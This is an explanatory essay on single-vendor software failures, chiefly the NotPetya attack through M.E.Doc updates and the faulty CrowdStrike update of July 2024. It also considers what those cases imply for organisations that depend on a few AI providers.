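# Single-vendor software failures from NotPetya to CrowdStrike, and what they imply for dependence on a few AI providers

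## How one vendor's fault reaches many organisations

In a single-vendor software failure, a problem at one software company (the vendor) leaves many of the organisations that rely on its products or services unable to use their systems. The problem may be a programming mistake, a break-in or an outage of the vendor's own computers. The affected customers may have nothing else in common. NotPetya, one of the two best-known cases, disabled a Danish shipping line and a hospital system in Pennsylvania on the same day.

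NotPetya is malware that spread across the world on 27 June 2017, after attackers hid a backdoor (a concealed way in) in updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. According to Steinberg, Stepan and Neary's *NotPetya* (2021), about a million businesses, or 80% of those in Ukraine, used M.E.Doc to pay their taxes. The shipping line Maersk was among the victims, and the White House assessed the total damage at $10 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020), but charges are not findings of guilt.

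On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. CrowdStrike denied in *Technical Details on Today's Outage* (2024) that a cyberattack had caused the crash. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that share suggests, because CrowdStrike's customers include enterprises that run many critical services.

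NotPetya and the CrowdStrike crash both began with an update from a trusted vendor, so a customer who checked where the file came from would have found nothing wrong in either case. Only NotPetya involved an attacker, and some of its damage depended on malice. ESET (2017), a security firm that analysed the backdoor, reported that the attackers did all they could to make the encrypted data unrecoverable. CrowdStrike, by contrast, withdrew its bad file after 78 minutes and worked to get its customers running again. Its update still reached millions of machines in one morning, which shows that a fault can spread that widely without malice.

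Many organisations now also rely on the same few AI providers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run AI models and sell access to them. Whether this carries the same danger depends on how a fault gets from the vendor to the customer and what damage it can do there.

### Automatic updates and privileges

An update channel is the route by which a vendor sends new code or data to its customers' machines, usually automatically. Customers accept this arrangement because software contains undiscovered flaws, and once a serious one becomes public, those who update slowly risk being attacked before they fix it. *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, describes this as a race between attackers and defenders. In May 2017, a month before NotPetya, the WannaCry ransomware spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched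 in newer versions of the system. Steinberg and colleagues put the losses at about $4 billion and note that millions of machines still lacked the patch afterwards.

Because of cases like this, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to update by default, as soon as possible and ideally automatically. According to the technology news site The Stack, it suggests installing updates within five days for software that faces the internet, a week for operating systems and applications, and two weeks for internal systems, or sooner when attackers are exploiting a flaw. In May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that AI tools were speeding up the discovery of flaws and that a rush of urgent updates would follow. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that the agency again urged automated updating where possible.

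The NCSC also advises organisations to test updates on their own systems and to consider a staged rollout, which means releasing an update to a small group first and to others only if nothing breaks. This is sensible, but it conflicts with the advice to update quickly, and the conflict is sharpest for security software. Several times a day, CrowdStrike sends out files of the kind that caused the crash, in response to newly discovered attack techniques. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the 19 July release as part of "regular operations". A customer who held back each file for a week of testing would go that week without protection against the newest techniques.

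The harm a bad update can do depends on the privilege of the software it changes, meaning what the operating system allows that software to do. An ordinary program can read and change some of a computer's files, and if it crashes, the user can restart it. Code in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can do far more, and a fault there can crash the whole computer.

Security vendors accept that risk for several reasons, which Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) set out a week after the CrowdStrike crash. A program in the kernel can watch activity across the entire system and load early in the start-up sequence, before malware that hides there. It may also inspect heavy network traffic faster, and it resists tampering, so an intruder who has gained administrator rights should still be unable to switch it off. But such code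 "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". Microsoft argued that vendors could keep a small sensor in the kernel and handle everything else, including updates, in ordinary programs that can recover from a crash. Microsoft has an interest here, since it owns Windows and sells its own security software, but it had also moved parts of Windows out of the kernel, including the code that reads font files.

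Software without kernel access can be dangerous too. M.E.Doc was an accounting program, but the backdoor that ESET analysed in it could run commands on a customer's computer, copy files from it and launch any program the attackers sent.

### Shared causes and cascades

Organisations can fail together in two ways. In a correlated failure, many organisations or systems fail from a shared cause, as CrowdStrike's customers did when they received the same file. In a cascade, a failure spreads from the systems first hit to others that depend on them. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014), a paper on industrial control systems, gives the 2003 American blackout as an example. It traces the blackout to a software bug in the alarm system of one Ohio control room. The loss of power then cut off water and communications and disrupted air traffic. A water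 utility could be hit without running the faulty alarm software, because it depended on electricity.

Insurance research makes the same distinction using two easily confused terms. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) uses "systematic" for risk from an outside factor that affects everyone and "systemic" for risk from trouble that spreads among the members of a system. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021) also uses "systemic" for risks that spread across interdependent systems.

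Real events can combine a common cause with contagion. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* classes NotPetya as contagion, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) cites research that used NotPetya to document how a cyber shock moves from firm to firm along supply chains. These descriptions fit the later stages, but the first victims had a common cause, the M.E.Doc update, and the malware spread through networks to other machines only afterwards. The last people to lose money included truckers who served Maersk's ports, whose own computers did not have to be infected for them to suffer losses. Steinberg and colleagues report an estimate from the head of one American trucking association that the unreimbursed costs to truckers and trucking companies alone ran to tens of millions of dollars.

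Simultaneous failure is weak evidence of a cascade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about infrastructure services that rely on the same automated components. A common weakness can bring down several of them under similar conditions, so the correlation alone does not show that one brought down another. To establish a cascade, an investigator has to find something that the second organisation needed and the first stopped supplying. The difference matters in practice because an organisation that leaves a vendor avoids that vendor's faulty updates, but can still come to a halt if its suppliers keep using the vendor.

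Correlated failure is most dangerous in a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that one fault or attack can affect most of them. Whether a product forms a monoculture depends on which population one counts, and worldwide market share was a poor guide to the risk from both M.E.Doc and CrowdStrike. Nearly all businesses in Ukraine used M.E.Doc, though it was obscure elsewhere. CrowdStrike's update hit fewer than 1% of Windows machines, but a disproportionate share of those were in organisations that other people rely on.

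### Four routes from a vendor to its customers

In a hijacked update, attackers break into the vendor and insert their own code into an update, which the vendor then distributes without knowing. In 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network-management software, sent out updates containing a backdoor planted by Russia's foreign intelligence service. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that nearly 18,000 customers received the code and that the intruders exploited a smaller, high-value group of them, mainly for espionage. The number of customers who receive a hijacked update is therefore only an upper limit on the number the attackers harm through it. NotPetya came much closer to that limit, because the attackers behind it wanted destruction and had no reason to be selective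 or quiet.

**A faulty update.** A vendor's own update channel delivers its mistake to all its customers. The standard example is CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024. Fast updates help against attackers, but they also spread mistakes quickly. CrowdStrike corrected the file within 78 minutes, by which time the faulty version had reached millions of machines.

A vendor's fault can reach many organisations when a central service they need stops working, even if nothing harmful reaches their own computers. Change Healthcare, which passes claims, payments and prescription data between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, suffered a cyberattack on 21 February 2024. HealthITSecurity's *Change Healthcare cyberattack affecting hospital finances, care access* reports that the company handles 15 billion transactions a year, touching one in every three patient records.

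The American Hospital Association (2024) surveyed hospitals from 9 to 12 March, more than two weeks after the attack. Of the roughly 1,000 that replied, 94% reported a financial impact and 74% an impact on direct patient care. Most had found workarounds but described them as very labour-intensive. Hospitals in trouble had more reason to answer, and the association represents their interests, so the true shares may be somewhat lower. This kind of outage fits both definitions given above, because the hospitals failed together from a shared cause that reached them through a service they depended on.

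**A flaw in a shared component.** Developers usually build programs largely from existing components, so a flaw in a popular component is present in every product that contains it. Log4j, a free component that records what a system is doing, was in thousands of software packages when a flaw in it became public in December 2021. The flaw gave attackers an easy way to take broad control of a machine. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Log4j had no customer list, so organisations first had to find out where they were running it. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response.

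The Board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to survive for a decade or longer, yet it found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted. As of July 2022, it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw. The finding on exploitation is tentative, because the Board also found that nobody collected authoritative figures. Exploitation may have been lower than predicted because a flaw in a component does nothing until somebody attacks a system that contains it, which gives defenders time to respond. CrowdStrike's update, by contrast, needed no further step to crash a machine.

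### What an AI provider supplies

AI providers mostly sell a remote service. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the provider's computers run the model, and the output comes back. Providers also sell applications built on their models. Some of these, such as coding agents, work on the customer's machines, where they can edit files and run commands with the permissions the user grants. Other software companies build the models into their own products, so an organisation may depend on an AI provider it has no contract with.

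An outage of a central service is the route that applies most clearly to AI providers. When a provider's computers stop responding, every product that calls them loses the functions that depend on them, much as hospitals lost claims processing. The harm depends on what the customer was using the model for and whether its staff can do the work another way for a few hours or weeks.

AI providers can also spread faulty updates. A provider can change a model on its own servers, and customers who call that model then get the new behaviour without installing anything. A bad change would probably produce worse or different answers rather than crash customers' computers, because the model does not run in their kernels. Such answers are harder to notice than a machine that will not start.

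Hijacked updates mainly threaten software that customers install, including coding agents and the code libraries that connect a program to a model. A coding agent with permission to run commands already has much of the power that the M.E.Doc backdoor gave attackers, and an attacker who took over the agent's update channel would gain that power.

With AI, the shared component is the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that AI agents built on the same underlying model can all fail on the same input, and that people may mistake their agreement for reliability. Unlike the Log4j flaw, which lay in one identifiable feature and was removed by an upgrade, a model's blind spot has no such location and may stay unknown until someone happens on the input that exposes it.

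Models may also spread common weaknesses through the code they write. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that if a few AI systems write most new software, programs from unrelated companies will grow more alike, even if those companies know of no vendor they share. But the paper also points out that cybersecurity already relies on shared code and a small group of defensive vendors, so AI may be adding to an old problem more than creating a new one. It adds that developers could instruct models to vary their work. That would reduce the risk only if the mistakes varied too, since two programs can look different and still contain the same flaw.

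## How NotPetya spread from a hijacked Ukrainian update to global firms

### Why so many firms ran M.E.Doc

M.E.Doc was widely used because of Ukraine's tax system. The country has run an electronic system for value-added tax since 2015, and businesses file their tax invoices in it through either a state website or commercial software, according to Integra International's *Ukraine E Invoicing*. M.E.Doc, made by the Kyiv company Intellect Service, was the most popular of these programs. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, states that the government required all vendors in the country to use it. That is probably too strong, since the state website existed, but the website may not have been much of an alternative. After the attack, the European Business Association in Ukraine asked the government to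 get its online tax office fully working so that companies could use it instead of M.E.Doc, and to give guidance to businesses that had missed June's invoice deadlines because of the attack.

Companies also used M.E.Doc to exchange documents such as invoices and contracts, so a firm had more reason to install it if its customers already had it. The vendor's chief executive, Olesia Bilousova, said in Interfax-Ukraine's *M.E.Doc software installed at some 1 million computers* that it was on about a million computers, while Steinberg and colleagues give a figure of a million businesses. One installation could keep the books of several organisations, so neither figure can be easily converted into the other. Foreign companies with a Ukrainian branch also had to file taxes there, which brought the program onto the networks of multinationals.

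### The backdoor in the updates

The attackers had used a software company to reach other targets before. ESET (2017) found that the group, which it calls TeleBots, broke into a different Ukrainian software firm between January and March 2017 and went from there into the networks of several financial institutions.

The attackers used an administrator's stolen login at Intellect Service, according to *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) by Talos, Cisco's security research group. Colleagues of the Talos researchers arrived in Ukraine two days after the attack and examined the vendor's servers with its permission. Steinberg and colleagues cite a report that one of those servers had gone four years without an update.

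ESET then examined every M.E.Doc update from 2017 and found the backdoor in at least three, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June (21 June, according to American prosecutors). The attackers had placed it inside a five-megabyte file of mostly M.E.Doc's own working code. ESET thought it very unlikely that they could have done this without access to the program's source code.

M.E.Doc regularly checked the vendor's server for updates, and the backdoor ran as part of that check. It collected email settings, passwords and EDRPOU company numbers, which every organisation doing business in Ukraine has. It then added the company numbers to the ordinary update request, and the server's reply could contain commands for the infected computer. A security team looking for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have found none, because the backdoor communicated only through the vendor's official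 server.

The attackers could use the company numbers to identify whose network they were in. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), they looked up some of the numbers on a vendor-hosted website that returned the organisation's name. They could therefore have chosen their victims individually, as the SolarWinds intruders later did. ESET suspected that they sometimes did, because it found another TeleBots backdoor that seemed to have arrived through M.E.Doc, but it called this speculation.

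The published accounts give no sign that the attackers were selective on 27 June. Talos found this odd, because attacking so openly meant giving up a hidden route into most of Ukraine's businesses. It concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers were unlikely to have done so unless they already had, or could easily get, similar access to their most important targets.

### The failed attempt in May

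The attackers had already used the backdoor once, with little success. On 18 May, three days after the second of the compromised updates, ransomware known as XData appeared on Ukrainian computers immediately after M.E.Doc ran. It could steal Windows passwords and copy itself around a company's network, much as NotPetya would, but it infected few organisations. Somebody then posted the master decryption keys on a public forum, ESET released a decryption tool, and the incident got little press.

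ESET later offered an explanation based on the release dates. On 17 May, the day before the ransomware went out, Intellect Service had released another update, without the backdoor. ESET hypothesized that the attackers did not expect this update. By the time they sent out the ransomware, most customers had installed the clean version, which removed the backdoor from their machines.

If this is right, the vendor unknowingly disrupted an attack. An automatic update removed the backdoor from customers' computers two days after an earlier one had installed it. The attackers do not seem to have solved this problem by moving faster. In June they waited five days after the compromised update, compared with three in May, while Intellect Service was releasing a new version roughly every six days. ESET mentions no routine release in that five-day gap, though one might have saved many companies.

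The dates fit this explanation well, but ESET had not examined the vendor's server when it proposed it, and had earlier suggested that the May attack might have been a test before a bigger one. The small number of infections also misled ESET at the time. A compromised update should have hit far more machines, so ESET assumed that the attackers had sent malicious messages through M.E.Doc's internal messaging system. The vendor's good luck in May therefore helped conceal the hijacked update channel for almost six more weeks.

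### Three hours on 27 June

The June update had installed the backdoor days earlier, but NotPetya itself didn't arrive until 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. Cisco Talos reconstructed that morning's attack from the vendor's logs. An intruder using the stolen login took full control of the update server shortly before 09:00 UTC. By 09:12 the server was forwarding customers' update requests to a machine the attackers controlled, which sent back the malware. American prosecutors say that machine was in France.

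The forwarding stopped at 12:31, and the intruder restored the original settings two minutes later. Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside the three hours and twenty minutes that the forwarding lasted. The infection did not require anyone at a customer's office to click on anything.

Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in the country, a small fraction of the million M.E.Doc installations even if many infections went unreported. Part of the difference may be that the attack could reach only computers that had the compromised update and were running M.E.Doc during the window. Reuters' *Ukraine software firm says computers compromised after cyber attack* (2017) reports that Bilousova said on 5 July that the backdoor was on every computer that had not been offline during the attack. If so, many more companies were exposed to the attackers than lost their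 data.

For the first week, Intellect Service denied that its software, M.E.Doc, was involved. According to RFE/RL, police seized the company's servers on 4 July, and the interior minister, Arsen Avakov, said the servers had begun sending out a virus again that afternoon and that his officers had stopped a second attack. The company admitted the hack the next day. Interfax-Ukraine reported that a minister accused it of ignoring security warnings and that the state tax service stopped using the program. Businesses did not abandon it to the same degree. Integra International still lists M.E.Doc, whose vendor now calls itself Linkos Group, among the country's widely used systems for exchanging documents.

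### How it spread inside a company

NotPetya spread beyond the computers that ran M.E.Doc by searching the network for every other computer it could reach. Had it stayed on those first computers, most victims would have lost only a few machines in the accounts department. *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis*, Gofman's study for Microsoft of the malware's network behaviour, describes how it got into the computers it found.

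NotPetya first tried to spread using stolen logins. Windows can keep the login details of people who have signed in to a computer in its memory, and NotPetya carried a tool for extracting them. It then used those details to sign in to other machines and run copies of itself there, through the same remote-control tools that administrators use for legitimate work. A domain administrator's login was far more useful for this than an ordinary employee's, which might give access to very little, because domain administrators manage all the computers on the network and can get into almost all of them.

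Where the logins failed, NotPetya tried two exploits, which are pieces of code that use a software flaw. The better known was EternalBlue, which WannaCry had used the month before. Steinberg and colleagues write that America's National Security Agency had kept it secret for five years until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. EternalBlue worked only on machines that still lacked Microsoft's patch.

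The two methods were much more damaging together than either was alone. EternalBlue could get into an unpatched computer without a password. If an administrator had signed in to that computer, NotPetya could then take the administrator's login from memory and use it to infect fully patched machines, so a company could lose all its computers even if only one was unpatched.

Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting their other software. *Ukraine finally battens down*, an August 2017 Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, adds that users of unlicensed programs could not apply security patches, and that a 2016 survey had found 82% of Ukraine's software to be unlicensed. But the attackers did not need an unpatched machine to start from, because the hijacked update put NotPetya directly onto the computer that ran M.E.Doc. If an administrator's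 login was in memory there, patching the other machines made little difference.

### Why paying did not help

After copying itself to other computers, NotPetya encrypted files and restarted the machine. It showed a fake Windows disk-repair message while it encrypted more of the drive, then displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin.

Ransomware criminals normally keep a way to undo the damage, since victims will stop paying if nobody ever gets their files back. NotPetya's developers took the disk-locking code from an existing criminal program, Petya, and changed it so that the damage could not be undone. ESET found that the attackers could not supply a working key, and a victim could not have entered one anyway, because the keys contained characters that the ransom screen did not accept. Separate code encrypted individual files without marking them, which made it hard even to tell which files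 it had damaged. ESET at first blamed some of this on programming mistakes.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief during the attack, said that Microsoft did manage to break the encryption on the company's machines, but only one device at a time. With tens of thousands of dead computers, Maersk could not recover that way.

### How it left Ukraine

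Unlike WannaCry, which searched the open internet for vulnerable machines, NotPetya used EternalBlue only against addresses on the local network. It could therefore reach a company in another country only through an existing connection to an infected network.

ESET found that the affected companies abroad had virtual private network (VPN) links to branches or business partners in Ukraine. A VPN is an encrypted connection that lets computers in distant offices work together as if they were on the same local network. The encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, but it does not stop malware that is already inside one of the offices. NotPetya could therefore reach all the offices that a multinational had joined into one network.

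A victim's connection to Ukraine could be indirect. Talos saw early infections at organisations with no obvious tie to the country, and the Heritage Valley hospital system in Pennsylvania shows how this could happen. NotPetya infected its first computer there at 07:23 local time, a little over two hours after the attack began in Kyiv, through a link to another infected organisation, which the US Department of Justice does not name. The malware then used stolen logins to spread through the system of two hospitals and 78 smaller sites. Staff lost access to patients' histories and had to repeat laboratory work before operations. The systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery were out of use for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month.

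Companies with less connected networks did better. Crosignani and colleagues found that the British advertising group WPP lost far less than the other large firms they studied, which they attribute to its systems not being fully integrated.

Researchers disagree about whether the attackers meant to hit foreign companies. Steinberg and colleagues think Russia wanted to punish firms for doing business in Ukraine. ESET thinks the large corporations abroad were most probably unintended collateral damage, and that the attackers underestimated how far their malware would spread. ESET's reading fits better with the limit on EternalBlue, and with NotPetya also hitting Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-owned energy companies. But M.E.Doc's users plainly included multinationals, so the attackers must have accepted that self-spreading malware released into those networks might spread beyond Ukraine.

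### Maersk's collapse

Maersk, which handled nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa to file its Ukrainian tax returns. The compromised update reached that computer on 22 June, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). On 26 June, the day before the attack, a domain administrator signed in to the same machine.

Maersk was about to move that server to the cloud, and the administrator had logged on to take a routine inventory, Banks explained in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019). As a result, the first login NotPetya stole at Maersk was one of the most powerful in the company. Within seven minutes, the malware had infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers and, according to Banks, had more or less run out of machines to infect.

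Banks said that Maersk had installed the patch against EternalBlue, but Steinberg and colleagues report that some servers still ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and that IT executives had warned about both patching and the lack of barriers between parts of the network. Maersk had planned and budgeted for a redesign, but it did not count towards the executives' bonuses and never happened. The two accounts are compatible, since a stolen administrator's login would have given NotPetya access to patched machines anyway. Banks guessed that NotPetya would have hit only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had given administrators their powers on request and for limited periods. If that is right, Maersk's internal arrangements contributed much more to the damage than the extent of its M.E.Doc use.

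Maersk's staff could not have reacted in time. They needed about two hours to disconnect the global network according to Steinberg and colleagues, and six to eight according to Banks's later recollection. A support team that went through the Copenhagen headquarters found eight of 3,492 computers working. The internet-based telephones had also stopped working.

At 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals, crane operators could not load or unload ships, some of which carried more than 15,000 containers. Truckers queued outside, and refrigerated cargo needed temporary power to keep it from spoiling. The booking system, the shipping line's main source of revenue, was also down, so employees took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts and kept records on paper. Some operations still worked, which Banks credited partly to the company's openness. Port authorities knew why Maersk could not complete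 its customs paperwork, and for four weeks they let it move goods and file the forms afterwards.

### The copy in Lagos

The recovery team, working from Britain with the consultancy Deloitte, found backups for most of the servers but no copy of Maersk's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that records users and what each can access. Without it, Maersk could not easily bring the restored servers back into use.

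Maersk had about 150 servers, called domain controllers, that each held the directory. They constantly copied changes to one another, so if one failed, the others could restore it. This protected against a broken disk or a fire in one office, but not against malware that reached all of them within minutes, and Maersk had no plan for losing the whole set. "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with," the company's security chief, Andy Powell, recalled in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*.

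After calling hundreds of IT staff around the world, the team found one intact copy of the directory in a West African office that a power cut had taken offline before NotPetya reached it. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the office's connection was too slow to send the data, so staff removed the hard drive and flew it to Europe. Steinberg and colleagues place the office in Ghana and say an employee carried the drive to Nigeria to hand it over, but Banks and Powell, two executives who were closer to the events, both place the office in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks estimated that the copy saved as much as four weeks. Rebuilding the directory still took nine days, which Powell did not think was good enough.

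In the best-known summary of the recovery, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes him as calling this "a heroic effort". The PC figure is harder to reconcile with Banks's stage-by-stage account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, which lists only 2,000 new laptops between the fourth day and the ninth. Steinberg and colleagues also report that employees waited nearly two weeks for their computers. The ten-day figure is probably more accurate for the core of the network than for employees' computers. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the global applications were restored after 13 days, and estimates of the time to full recovery range from nearly two months to three.

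Banks put the number of extra people brought in from Deloitte and IBM at 10,000. Maersk also trained sales and support staff to set up PCs, which freed its technicians for other work. It planned to send the new Windows installation to every office on USB sticks, but no shop had enough of them, so it sent the installation over its partners' networks and copied it onto sticks locally. Maersk was also lucky that NotPetya attacked only Windows, which left its Linux machines and mainframes untouched.

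### The attribution to Russian military intelligence

ESET linked NotPetya to the hacking group TeleBots within days, because it looked for almost the same types of file as KillDisk, which TeleBots had used to wipe disks in December 2016, and because the group's other tools had reached victims through M.E.Doc. ESET also connects TeleBots with the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in December 2015, but it does not say which state, if any, was behind them. Similar code and shared servers can show that the same group probably carried out two attacks, but not who employs its members.

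On 15 October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh, in the same federal district as the Heritage Valley hospitals, indicted six people it identified as officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice accuses four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, of developing parts of NotPetya. The indictment lists "Telebots" as one of researchers' names for the unit, so the prosecutors and ESET are describing the same group.

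Outsiders can check mostly the technical parts of the charges. Prosecutors say that the attackers redirected update traffic from 12:14 to 15:31 Moscow time, which matches Talos's logs to within a few minutes. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks because prosecutors could have drawn on Talos's findings, published three years earlier. The claims about individual defendants, including that Andrienko, Pliskin and others celebrated after the attack, rest on evidence that the indictment does not set out. The attribution also mattered commercially because insurers of Merck and Mondelez, two corporate victims, argued that their policies did not cover warlike acts by a state.

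## How a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's own staff wrote the file that crashed customers' computers on 19 July 2024, put it through the company's usual checks and sent it out through the usual update channel. No intruder or stolen login was involved. The file was dangerous because of a programming mistake already on those computers, in a version of CrowdStrike's software that customers had installed months earlier.

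### The Falcon sensor and its two kinds of update

The Falcon sensor is the part of CrowdStrike's Falcon security product that runs on customers' laptops, desktops and servers. It records what programs are doing, compares this with patterns that suggest an attack, and can block a program that matches. It also reports to CrowdStrike, which can write a pattern to detect a technique used against one customer and so protect the others.

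Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the Windows kernel. Windows notifies this driver when a program creates, for example, a file or a named pipe, which is a channel that programs use to pass data to each other. The driver can stop a malicious program before it does harm. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, defended this design under oath in September 2024, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). He said that a criminal group called Scattered Spider regularly gets into the kernel to disable security tools, and that a sensor outside the kernel would struggle to stop this. When a congresswoman suggested that working in the kernel was the most effective way but not the only one, he answered that it was the industry standard.

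CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. The first is to release a new version of the sensor, which it does gradually. The company tests each version, runs it on its own computers, offers it to early adopters and then makes it available to everyone. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The other kind of update, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, consists of data files containing new patterns for the sensor to look for. Meyers testified that the company sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day, each to all customers in one session. Because the files contained no program code, CrowdStrike did not send them to early adopters first. Customers who chose to keep their sensors one or two versions behind still received each new data file immediately. On 19 July, only sensors older than version 7.11, which had come out almost five months before, were safe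 from the faulty file.

A data file can change what existing code does, and here that code ran in the kernel, although CrowdStrike reasoned that a data file cannot do anything by itself.

### Twenty-one inputs declared, twenty supplied

Version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor, released on 28 February 2024, could detect attacks that misuse named pipes and similar Windows mechanisms. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how this worked. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor gathered information about the event into a list of inputs. A component called the Content Interpreter then compared the inputs with the patterns in a data file, Channel File 291. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote those patterns by filling in a template that had one field for each input.

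The file defining the template declared 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, so an engineer could write a pattern that depended on the missing 21st input.

For almost five months this made no difference, because every pattern CrowdStrike released for this template before July had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the interpreter didn't need to read the 21st input. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, and one had a specific criterion in the 21st field, so the interpreter had to read the 21st input to compare it with that criterion.

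The list held 20 memory addresses, each pointing to one input. Programs count positions from zero, so the addresses occupied positions 0 to 19, but the new pattern required position 20. The interpreter did not check this number against the length of the list, so it read whatever came next in memory and treated it as a 21st address. The driver then checked whether the address was zero, which would have meant an empty entry. It was not, so the driver tried to read from that address, where there was no valid memory.

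Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. Microsoft confirmed from crash reports that one occurred in CrowdStrike's driver but did not trace how the data file led to it. Because the driver runs in the kernel, Windows stopped the whole machine and showed a blue error screen. CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from bad content, but its published crash record shows a type of memory fault that a program's own error handling cannot catch.

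Some of CrowdStrike's shorter explanations are misleading about where the mistake was. The *Executive Summary* (2024) states that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which suggests that the July file had one too many. Meyers told Congress that the problem was like moving a chess piece to a square that was not on the board. But the full analysis gives 21 as the correct number. The July file followed the template definition, so the mistake was in the sensor's code, which CrowdStrike fixed by making it supply 21 inputs.

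The defect was in the driver's code, which had gone through the slow, careful release process. SecurityWeek, which reported that Microsoft had evaluated and signed the driver, attributed the failure more to the content passed to the driver than to the driver itself. The content did trigger the failure, but the driver's code supplied too few inputs and lacked a check that would have prevented the crash.

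The staged rollout of version 7.11 had not exposed the defect, because nothing in that rollout made the sensor read a 21st input. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a similar failure at Google Cloud in 2025. Google had released new code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part did not run until a later policy change triggered it. Releasing code gradually gives limited protection if the data that controls it then arrives everywhere at once.

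### The checks that missed the fault

CrowdStrike could first have caught the mismatch when it compiled the sensor's source code into a finished program. Nothing in that step compared the number of inputs in the template definition with the number that the code supplied. CrowdStrike wrote such a check on the day of the crash and found no other template with the same problem.

CrowdStrike then ran automated tests with a fixed set of 12 cases, mainly to confirm that the new template detected what it was supposed to. Staff chose the data for those cases by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time. The company also ran a stress test on 5 March to see how the template affected a variety of systems. That test used a pattern designed to match any possible value, so it could not reveal the fault either. Microsoft's certification tests ran with the data files that were current at the time,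 none of which used the 21st input.

CrowdStrike then released four patterns without trouble, one on 5 March and three between 8 and 24 April. It later listed these releases among its reasons for trusting the July update, but they showed only that patterns that didn't use the 21st input worked.

Before each release, a program called the Content Validator checked the new data file against the template definition. The definition specified 21 inputs, so the validator passed a file that used all 21. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error. Meyers said the company had used the validator for over a decade, and told one congressman that nobody had failed to follow the process. This is worse than if somebody had skipped a step, because it means the normal process let the file through.

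The Stack criticised CrowdStrike for relying on the validator instead of testing how such updates behaved on real machines. Testing on real machines looks like the easiest of the missed chances to catch the fault. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template with one pattern in March, but it did not run each later pattern through the interpreter before release. The July file crashed computers at the next named-pipe event after the sensor loaded it. These events are common in Windows, so a single test computer would very probably have crashed within minutes.

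A bounds check in the sensor could still have prevented the crash by comparing the requested position with the length of the list before the sensor tried to read that position. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July.

A staged rollout of the data file would have been the last defence, limiting the crashes to the first group of computers to receive it. The other computers might have had to wait only about two hours for the new protection, because CrowdStrike identified and replaced the faulty file within 78 minutes. A fault that took days to appear would require a longer wait.

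The 12 test cases, the stress test and the four earlier releases all missed the fault for the same reason, so together they provided little more assurance than any one of them. The failure was therefore less of a coincidence than Meyers's description of it as "kind-of a perfect storm of issues" suggests.

At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell recalled a faulty 2007 update from another security firm, Symantec, that had caused blue screens. Symantec responded by releasing updates incrementally, adding automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel.

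It is harder to judge whether CrowdStrike's working conditions contributed. The committee asked about an article in Semafor, a news site, in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that the company put speed ahead of quality. CrowdStrike denied in writing that poor quality control had caused the outage or that its staff faced rushed deadlines. Its root cause analysis doesn't settle the question because it covers code and procedures but not staffing.

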